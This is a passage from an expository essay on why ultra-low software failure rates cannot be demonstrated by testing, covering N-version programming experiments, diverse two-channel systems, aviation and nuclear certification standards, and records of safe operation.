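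Six of the programs never failed. The worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, about 126 such inputs would have been expected. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

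Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first program also failed. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Being taught the same material does not explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities.

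The result also undermines a testing method that some engineers had suggested, which was to run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept every answer on which they agreed. This would remove the need for a slow test oracle. But if the programmers of both versions misunderstood angles in the same way, the versions would agree on the wrong answer, and the test would pass it.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it fails to work. Voting helped in their experiment. According to figures they gave later, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed on about one input in a million,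 so the actual rate was nearly 40 times higher.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment over the following years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They also said the problem was too small to allow real diversity and the project lacked strict rules for communication between the programmers. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults before the programs entered service. They cited their own experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was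 identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted faults rather than failures. Two programs can have different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the code, and still fail on the same input. The UCLA papers didn't report how often the programs failed together, so they could not show that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification reduced diversity, because its 64 pages prescribed many of the algorithms. Their own specification described what the program should do and left the method to the programmer.

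A larger NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supports them. Four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to the UCLA team's. David Eckhardt and colleagues, including the critic John Kelly, ran them on 921,000 inputs and again found that the programs did not fail independently.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voted system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions produce the same wrong answer. If two versions fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system can stop. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces nothing when it should act has also failed. Joseph's position suits systems that can stop safely, such as a railway that can turn its signals red when versions disagree, while Knight and Leveson's suits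 systems that must keep working, such as the flight controls of an airliner in flight.

The objection that the programmers were students and the programs were small is stronger. The 27 programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson agree that professional programmers might behave differently. They are unsure how, and suggest that students may make more random errors than professionals. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

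The dispute matters less than it seems for ultra-high reliability. Even if a better process had removed every joint failure from a million inputs, the team could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence only that joint failures occur on fewer than three inputs in a million. At one input a second, a target of 10^-9 failures per hour is about ten million times stricter.

### Difficult inputs

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, where the version is a random choice from all the programs that teams might write from the specification. The average of θ over the operational profile is the failure probability of a typical version. On any one input, two separately written versions both fail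 with probability θ(x) squared. Averaging this over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise two versions fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs each have a 10 per cent chance of defeating a version, and that the rest never do. The failure probability of one version is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3. Independence would give 10^-6 for two versions. The real figure is

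0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4,

which is 100 times worse. When one version fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the probability that the other fails rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. The second version still makes the system ten times better, provided that one right answer is enough. Majority voting among three versions gains less, because two must be right. Its failure probability is 2.8 × 10^-4, only 3.6 times better than a single version. The same arithmetic applies to other layered defences, including several safeguards around an AI model, if the same inputs tend to get past all of them.

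Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions that teams write in deliberately different ways, perhaps with other algorithms or languages. Each method A and B then has its own pattern of difficulty, and

P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both methods. If 1 per cent of inputs are difficult for each method and half of these are shared, the joint failure probability in the example falls from 10^-4 to 5 × 10^-5. If none are shared, the versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Forcing teams to work differently can therefore help a great deal, but the assessor needs the covariance to claim a specific joint failure probability.

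Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that these formulas also describe an average over many possible pairs of programs, whereas an assessor has to judge one particular pair. In the example, a typical program fails on a tenth of the difficult inputs. Two programs might fail on the same tenth, so that the second adds nothing, or on separate tenths, so that the pair never fails. Even an assessor who knew θ perfectly would not know which pair had been delivered.

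Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways to estimate how dependent the versions' failures are in a particular system, and neither can establish ultra-high reliability. Observing the versions as they run would again require an infeasible amount of testing. Low dependence in earlier projects is limited evidence about a new system, as is any record of past successes.

Service experience is more encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that Airbus fleets had flown a vast number of hours with apparently no critical failure in their diverse flight control software. An Airbus A330 did have an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, because of a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in sensor data, but that software had no diverse backup. This record shows that diverse software can be very reliable, but it takes years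 of flying to collect, and it is hard to calculate from it how much of the reliability came from diversity.

### A complex program beside a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby looked for a design that would spare the assessor from estimating the covariance. They started from the protection system at Sizewell B, which had two channels, either of which could shut the reactor down alone. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so its required probability of failure on demand was 10^-3. The other channel was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor could reasonably think that it might have no design faults.

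Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Testing can support a claim about how often A fails. The assessor estimates the probability that B is fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby derive a limit for the whole system from these two quantities.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it has a fault, so every system failure requires that A fails on this demand and that B has a fault.
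3. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails. Then the probability of system failure is at most P(A fails and B has a fault).
4. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so the probability of both is the product of the two.

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd(A) × P(B is not fault-free).

When both channels are merely reliable, a failure of A suggests that the demand is difficult, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. But whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand. If the assessor already knows the probability that A fails and the probability that B has a fault, learning that A has failed does not change the second. The two events are therefore independent given those probabilities, and the assessor can multiply the probabilities.

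The limit is very cautious, because step 3 treats B as useless even if its only fault would cause a failure on one demand in a million. Still, a pfd of 10^-3 for A and a 1 per cent chance that B has a fault give a limit of 10^-5 for the whole system. Demonstrating that limit by testing the system would take about 300,000 failure-free demands for 95 per cent confidence.

The 10^-5 figure is an average over uncertainty about B. There is a 99 per cent chance that design faults will never make the system fail, and a 1 per cent chance that it could fail as often as once in a thousand demands.

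The design also needs a safe state that either channel can trigger. Shutting down a reactor is normally safe, but two channels can cause more needless shutdowns than one. Littlewood and Rushby also analysed such unwanted actions. Unwanted actions matter more in an aircraft, where a simple monitor might disable a complex system that was working properly.

### When the assessor's doubts are linked

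Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and the assessor's beliefs about them may depend on each other even though the events do not. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less sure of B too.

In a hypothetical case, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the engineers understood the requirements. If they did, pfd(A) is 10^-4 and B has a 10^-3 chance of containing a fault. If they did not, pfd(A) is 10^-2 and B has a 50 per cent chance of containing one. The assessor's averages are 2.0 × 10^-4 for A and 6.0 × 10^-3 for B, and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10^-6. The correct method, multiplying within each case and then averaging, gives 5.0 × 10^-5, which is about 42 times higher. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1 per cent chance of a shared misunderstanding.

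Littlewood and Rushby argue that difficult demands should not link the assessor's beliefs, because a proof about B covers every demand alike. They trace any link to causes that both channels share, such as wrong requirements or a common sensor. They therefore propose that the assessor put a probability C on a common fault that makes A fail on every demand and leaves B faulty. If C absorbs all the dependence, the limit becomes approximately

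C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A is the assessor's average probability that A fails on a demand, and P_B is the average probability that B has a fault.

They thought C could plausibly be as low as 10^-7 for a simple pair of channels, but suggested using 10^-5, in line with UK nuclear assessors, who do not accept lower claims for faults common to several channels. With C at 10^-5, P_A at 10^-4 and P_B at 10^-3, the limit is 1.01 × 10^-5. Reducing P_B a hundredfold would barely change the limit.

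This treatment is harsh, since a system that failed on every demand would fail its first test, unless the oracle was based on the same misunderstanding. A milder treatment would still need a number for mistakes that both channels share and that testing has missed. An assessor claiming 10^-9 would have to show that these mistakes contribute less than that, which neither the tests of A nor the proof of B can do if both start from the same wrong requirement.

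Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" simple channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. They accepted that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent.

### A case where the doubts may be separate

Burns and Littlewood applied the method to a continuously running system in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. They considered only timing failures, in which a control program finishes a calculation after its deadline. Channel A performs every function on fast, complicated hardware, and engineers measure its calculation times. Channel B performs only the critical calculations, under a much simpler schedule, and engineers calculate its longest possible running time from models of the code and the processor. The system misses a deadline only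 when both channels do. By the same steps as before, its failure rate per hour is at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B has a fault.

Burns and Littlewood argue that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels can be independent here, because measuring one channel relies on none of the assumptions used to calculate the limits of the other. They assume that the deadlines themselves are correct. The test oracle is also simple, because it only has to decide whether a calculation finished on time.

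If A runs for 4,605 hours, a little over six months, without missing a deadline, the assessor can be 99 per cent sure that A misses deadlines at a rate below 10^-3 per hour. Burns and Littlewood think the assessor's doubt about B could reasonably be below 10^-3, and possibly below 10^-4. They conclude that a system failure rate below 10^-7 per hour is quite reasonable.

Their example test supports that figure only if there is little doubt about B. With a flat prior, the average failure rate of A after 4,605 clean hours is 2.2 × 10^-4 per hour. A doubt of 10^-3 about B gives 2.2 × 10^-7 for the system, just above their figure, while a doubt of 10^-4 gives 2.2 × 10^-8. Reaching 10^-9 with a doubt of 10^-4 would take 100,000 clean hours, or about 14 months on ten machines. A large project could do that, whereas a direct test of the whole system would need billions of hours. The test of A can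 be so much shorter because of the factor of 10^-4, which is a judgement about the analysis of B.

The history of such analysis suggests caution about that judgement. Burns and Littlewood give the example of the CAN bus, a network that connects a car's electronic units. In 1994, researchers published a proof about the timing of its messages, and manufacturers used the method in at least 20 million cars. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw in the theory that could make its results too optimistic. In another case, from 1993, a processor handbook gave the wrong delay for one instruction. Burns and Littlewood say that neither error would have caused a missed deadline, because the designs had slack. Both errors still show that B could have a fault for reasons its engineers had no cause to suspect.

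The claim also covers only late answers. If the engineers chose deadlines that were too long for stable flight, the aircraft could crash even though both channels met them. Burns and Littlewood leave that risk, and the risk of wrong answers, to other parts of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Those parts would need to be just as strong for the whole system to reach 10^-9.

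### Two arguments about one system

An assessor can also combine different kinds of evidence about a single system, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. One leg might be a failure-free test and the other a proof of correctness, a combination that a British defence standard once suggested. The hope is that the two arguments will not share the same flaw. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* studies the idea by analogy with diverse software.

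As with programs, the assessor cannot just multiply the doubts. Two arguments that each leave a 10 per cent doubt would together leave 1 per cent if the doubts were independent. If both doubts come entirely from the same possibly wrong specification, 10 per cent remains. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that connect them. The network includes the system's true failure probability, whether the specification and the oracle are correct, and the results of the test and the proof. Doubt about the specification affects the test as well as the proof, because a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely.

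In one fairly plausible example, adding a successful proof to a failure-free test cut the doubt to a third. If the only doubt were whether the test had been long enough, a team could cut it from 3 per cent to 1 per cent by testing 31 per cent longer. But longer testing would not help if the oracle were faulty, so a proof may still be the better use of the money. A factor of three is much smaller than the gap between what testing can show and a claim of 10^-9.

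Littlewood and Wright also found that a completely successful second leg can sometimes reduce confidence. They take no position on whether this would happen when real experts judge real systems. Some invented numbers show how it could happen. An assessor thinks that the specification has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the oracle built from it will approve everything. The system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target if the specification is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. A system that misses its target has a 1 per cent chance of passing the tests with a correct oracle. After the system passes, the assessor is 94.7 per cent confident that it meets its target.

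The team then proves that the program satisfies the specification. Suppose that a wrong specification is usually too lax, so a proof against it is sure to succeed. Against the correct, more demanding specification, the team has an even chance of completing a proof for a good program and no chance for a bad one. The successful proof then raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 10.5 to 19 per cent. This also weakens the test evidence, and confidence in the system falls to 90.5 per cent. Confidence would have stayed at about 94.8 per cent if a proof had been as likely to succeed for a good program against the right specification as for any program against the wrong one.

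## How are aircraft and reactors approved without the demonstration?

Regulators approve airliners and reactors without tests showing that their software has an ultra-low failure rate. Aviation authorities ask for evidence of a disciplined development process and do not assign the software a failure rate. Britain's nuclear regulator accepts numerical claims about software reliability but limits how high they can be, and expects other equipment to provide the rest of the protection.

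### What a Level A developer must show

The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178, which the American standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. DO-178B appeared in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

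A manufacturer first works out the worst that could happen if the software went wrong. This determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Rushby and colleagues give the numbers for Levels A to D.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

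A Level A developer has to connect the needs of the aircraft to the machine code, step by step. The software requirements must follow from the requirements of the surrounding system, the detailed design must meet the software requirements, and the source code must match the design. Reviewers check every step, and for many objectives the reviewer must be someone who did not do the work. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. The developer must also plan the work in advance and control every change.

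Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations can show this. Level B requires only that each decision has come out both true and false. The other objective specific to Level A is to check any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to the source code. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, calls the Level A coverage requirement extremely costly and says studies have yet to substantiate its benefits.

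None of this gives a failure rate. Testers choose inputs to check each requirement and reach every part of the program, not to match how often each input will occur in flight. A program that passes every test could fail once in 10,000 hours or once in 10 billion.

In the 1985 edition of its software standard, RTCA explained that its committee had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining software errors and had found none it could trust to the level required. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes RTCA's warning in the current edition that meeting a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A safety engineer therefore cannot enter 10^-9 in a fault tree on the grounds that the software is Level A.

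The objectives would not support such a number anyway. For a hazardous condition, the FAA's limit is about 10^-7 per flight hour, a hundred times looser than for a catastrophic one, but Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's and requires more independent checking. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the practices in such standards improve the chances of success.

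### The British limit on claims for reactor software

In 1991, draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors said that nobody should assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) better than 10^-4 for safety-critical software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry, still gives 10^-4 as the best claim that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. ONR leaves open the possibility that better techniques will support a lower figure.

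ONR's reasons for this limit are the complexity of these systems and the difficulty of ruling out design faults, not the length of the test. ONR calculates that supporting 10^-4 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A claim of 10^-5 would need about 460,000, which a fast simulator might manage. Littlewood and Strigini, who reject any fixed limit, point out that safety systems range from a few lines of code with no operating system to the networks that control air traffic.

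By default, ONR accepts only a very weak claim, a pfd of about 0.3. To claim a lower pfd, the operator must provide two kinds of evidence, which ONR calls "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building". Production excellence means good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning, including tests of every function. For independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished system, preferably with different methods. If that team finds many faults, ONR's inspectors question the whole production process. For the most critical systems, engineers also translate the machine code back into a readable form to compare it with the specification, and run the complete system on site for a long period, such as a year, before the reactor starts up.

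Unlike the aviation authorities, ONR also highly recommends statistical testing, but only for systems that act on demand rather than continuously. Each test must start with the system in the same state.

If a reactor needs its protection system twice a year, a pfd of 10^-4 means the system would fail about once in 5,000 years, or 2.3 × 10^-8 times per hour. That rate is already in the ultra-high reliability range, although supporting the pfd claim takes only 46,000 tests. Flight control software has no such advantage because it is needed throughout the flight.

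Reactor protection at Sizewell B needed an overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-7. According to ONR, the operator typically divided this into 10^-3 for the software-based primary system and 10^-4 for the simpler secondary one. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the primary system's 10^-3 with high confidence.

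Multiplying the two figures assumes that the systems fail independently, and ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show this for two complex computer systems. ONR therefore expects the second system to be simple hardware when a function needs a pfd below 10^-4 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. ONR may accept two different computer systems, but only after a special review of the science and the precedents, with independent assessment where the system is complex.

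In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of the proposed British EPR, a French-designed reactor, required a pfd no worse than 10^-9. Even if they failed independently, two computer systems at ONR's limit of 10^-4 each would reach a combined pfd of only 10^-8, so other equipment would have to reduce it by at least another factor of ten. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in showing that a system meets it.

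### Safety integrity levels

Many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that depend on electronics or software. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of target failure probabilities. Engineers use a risk analysis to decide which level a safety function needs, then follow the development practices the standard recommends for that level. The last column of the table below comes from an advisory annex that Daniels and Tudor reprint.

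| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million |

The hours in the table are for the strict end of each band. Littlewood and Strigini object to giving each band two ends, because a user only wants to know that the failure rate is below some limit. Showing that a SIL 4 system's failure rate is below 10^-8 per hour would take a tenth of the hours in the table, which is still 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years.

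Nobody can run such a test, so a developer who claims SIL 4 for a continuously running system relies on having followed the recommended practices. Following them does not show that the failure rate is in the SIL 4 band. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users had not agreed on what following the practices for a given level shows about the finished system.

They think that the practices, like proof, support only a belief that the program has no dangerous faults, not any particular failure rate.

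In its guide, ONR accepts weaker reliability claims than the SIL bands allow. It expects the full SIL 4 practices for a claim of 10^-4, although the SIL 4 band goes down to 10^-5. SIL 2 practices initially support only 10^-2, the least demanding end of their band.

### Whether software should have a number at all

Everyone in this dispute agrees that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 before an aircraft enters service, but they disagree about what to do instead.

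In a 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini summarized the aviation approach as requiring a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody can prove that a system meets the requirement, using "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later acknowledged that some people considered this a caricature. They thought engineers should at least vary the software's assumed failure rate to see how much the risk to the aircraft changed. Regulators could also set a less strict requirement for a system's first years and openly treat that choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

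Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, wanted to abandon claims of ultra-low failure rates because no method could support them. He doubted that following a process was enough, because nobody had shown a reliable correlation between following a process model and product quality. The best results he knew of included two from the British company Praxis, which had measured 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a 27,000-line system for helicopter landings on ships, and 0.04 per thousand in a 100,000-line smart card project. These rates imply about six defects in the first program and four in the second. Most may be harmless, but at such rates it is hard to argue that a large program probably has no faults.

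Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical models of software failure. They argue that the standard model assumes a constant chance of success on each run, which is seldom true of real programs. In one of their examples, a program works 65,535 times and then fails because a counter overflows. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

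Littlewood and Strigini reply that these examples show people misusing the model. A test of a program that depends on the date must sample all the dates on which people will use it. They say testers have also known since at least 1997 how to handle programs that carry information from one run to the next. They still consider the standard model reasonable for reactor protection systems. Despite his view of ultra-low claims, Ladkin sides with them in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), where he argues that the examples do not satisfy the conditions for using the model.

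This answers the particular examples but not the general worry. A tester has to realise that the date matters before sampling dates correctly, and Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very hard to identify everything in a program's environment that it depends on. This difficulty is a reason to distrust very low failure figures from testing, but it is a much weaker objection to a claim of 10^-3 for a simple system that engineers understand well.

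Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical proof wherever practical, supported by testing, and on better requirements. They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick, in which people searched car software for 48 planted errors. Manual review, an existing tool and a new proof-based tool each found all 48. The proof-based tool, from D-RisQ, where Tudor works, was 60 to 80 per cent faster and also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. The trial is evidence that proof can save time, but it did not measure how often software checked this way will fail.

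Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect fear that demanding numbers tempts people to deceive themselves, and the poor record of very low estimates of accident probability supports them. But a regulator who approves an airliner without a numerical estimate is still judging probability, because approving a fleet that will fly 100 million hours makes sense only if the regulator thinks a catastrophic software failure in that time is unlikely. Leaving out the number makes this judgement harder to challenge.

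### The record of airliner software

Daniels and Tudor's strongest evidence for the aviation approach is the safety record. They write that investigators have never blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They count 27,012 commercial jets in service and conclude that nearly 30 years of experience have shown that the standard is sufficient.

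They do not give flight hours, but we can estimate them roughly. If the fleet averaged half its present size over those 30 years and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the total is about 1.2 billion hours. With no such loss in that time, we could be 95 per cent confident that the average rate, for all the critical software on an aircraft together, was below 2.5 × 10^-9 per hour. Testing in advance could not show a rate nearly this low.

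However, the figure is an average over many designs, some of them older aircraft with little or no DO-178B software. A single family has much less experience. Rushby and colleagues noted in 2014 that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. If none of them ended in a catastrophe caused by a coding fault, the 95 per cent limit is about 4.8 × 10^-8 per flight. For two-hour flights, that is about 2.4 × 10^-8 per hour, or 24 times the target of 10^-9. The A320 also entered service four years before DO-178B appeared, so its record is only partly evidence for that standard.

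The claim also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor describe four such accidents and consider requirements the weak point of avionics software.

- **Warsaw, 1993.** An A320 overran the runway. Its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the software waited for weight on both main landing gear struts.
- **São Paulo, 2007.** Another A320 overran. The pilot had pulled only one thrust lever into reverse, and the software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before either reverser could deploy.
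- **Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019.** Two aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor reading led the MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Four accidents in 1.2 billion hours is about 3 × 10^-9 per hour. The British regulators who devised the 10^-9 limit allowed 10^-7 for accidents caused by all of an aircraft's systems together, so the average is still very good. But the two 737 MAX accidents happened within two years of the type entering service, in a small fleet. People flying on a new type with a mistake in its requirements can face a much higher risk than the average.

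Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, and that some of these systems may have achieved ultra-high reliability. They object to treating it as evidence about the next aircraft before it flies. To use it that way, Daniels and Tudor would need to show that most systems had met the 10^-9 target and that DO-178 was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next type would meet it too.

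To illustrate such an estimate with invented numbers, suppose manufacturers have introduced 20 comparable types, and none has suffered a catastrophe from a coding fault. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next type will also avoid one is 21/22, or 95 per cent. If accidents caused by faulty requirements also count, two of the 20 types have failed, the A320 and the 737 MAX, and the probability falls to 19/22, or 86 per cent. Both figures are far below the FAA's expectation that a catastrophic failure will not happen in the life of a type. Littlewood and Strigini expect any honest estimate to fall short, but suggest that an assessor could combine such an estimate with evidence from testing and early operation.

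Rushby and colleagues think regulators already do something similar implicitly. When a new type enters service, regulators need confidence only in its first six months, when the fleet is small. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports another six months with more aircraft. For an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance of surviving each period that doubles the total flying so far is at least the 97.4 per cent calculated earlier. The method depends on regulators acting on the first sign of a fault, but they did not ground the 737 MAX worldwide until after the second crash.

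### Learned components in aircraft

Manufacturers now want to use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of from requirements that engineers write. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as possible uses.

The methods of DO-178C fit neural networks badly. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few tests can exercise nearly all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. A network whose numbers no longer change can give the same output every time for the same input, although EUROCAE describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other avionics software.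 The greater difficulty is that nobody has written down what the network should do for each input.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* contains the committee's analysis of why engineers cannot reliably apply the existing standards to AI. The committee has since been writing a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's own document list gave the end of 2026.

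The 10^-9 limit applies to the failure condition, whatever technology causes it. A learned component that could cause a catastrophe by itself would face the same requirement as any other part. Both the FAA and EASA allow a manufacturer to propose an alternative to DO-178C, but EASA requires equivalent software safety. That condition is hard to apply because DO-178C gives no failure rate for conventional software to compare against.

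A manufacturer could also put a simple conventional monitor beside the learned component, as in Littlewood and Rushby's design with one complex channel and one simple one. Suppose the component makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 hours, which a team could show with 95 per cent confidence by testing it for 3,000 hours without such an error. The pair would then reach a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour only if the chance that the monitor has a relevant fault were below one in a million, about 200 times smaller than the doubt of 2 × 10^-4 that Rushby thought reasonable for a proof. Rushby's figure would be enough if the component made errors less than once in 200,000 hours, but showing this would take 600,000 hours without an error, or 25 days on 1,000 simulators running in real time.

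The monitor must also be able to recognise a dangerous error. A simple program can check whether a proposed flight path stays above the terrain on a stored map. It is much harder for a simple program to tell whether a network has correctly identified a runway in fog, because the monitor would need its own reliable way to find the runway.

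## Can a record of safe operation close the gap?

Fleets in service run for far longer than anyone can test them beforehand, so they can provide evidence that testing cannot. Passengers and bystanders bear the risk while that evidence builds up. For an airliner, even a fleet's whole lifetime without a catastrophic failure is not enough to demonstrate the target rate. If the 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example flew all their 100 million hours without one, the record would support a rate below 3 × 10^-8 per hour with 95 per cent confidence, an upper limit 30 times the target.

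A record of safe operation can come closer to closing the gap when the fleet is larger and the reliability target is looser. The record counts in full only if the software and the conditions of use stay the same and somebody notices every failure.

### Software "proven in use"

An annex to IEC 61508 gives guidelines for estimating the reliability of existing software from its operating history. Engineers call software that qualifies on such evidence "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical claim, in which a client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant function never failed. Showing a failure rate below 10^-7 per hour with 99 per cent confidence takes 46 million failure-free hours, so the client seems to have more than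 enough.

Ladkin and Littlewood think the claim usually fails, because the formula needs independent trials and an operating system doesn't provide them. The system keeps information in memory, so its response to an input may depend on everything that has happened since it started. One trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shut-down, with every input and its timing. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, and the logs cover a tiny share of the possible sequences. Even restarting may not make the runs independent. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

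They also insist that the future mix of inputs be identical to the past one, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's logs would normally leave out maintenance sessions as irrelevant. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two mixes of inputs differ in only one item.

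The arithmetic does not require the new use to be identical to the old. If no situation is more than w times as common in the new use as in the old, the failure rate can rise at most w-fold. The client's 10^8 clean hours support a rate below 3 × 10^-8 with 95 per cent confidence, so the SIL 3 claim could still hold if no situation became more than about 3.3 times as common. This does not help with the maintenance mode, because the old record contains no instance of the triggering input, or when nobody knows which conditions matter. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

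Unnoticed failures weaken the claim just as a poor test oracle does. If users logged only one failure in ten, perhaps because they restarted a frozen machine and carried on, 10^8 "clean" hours would support a claim of only 3 × 10^-7 failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept operating history for software that returns to a known state after each use, as many reactor protection systems do.

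### How far a car must drive

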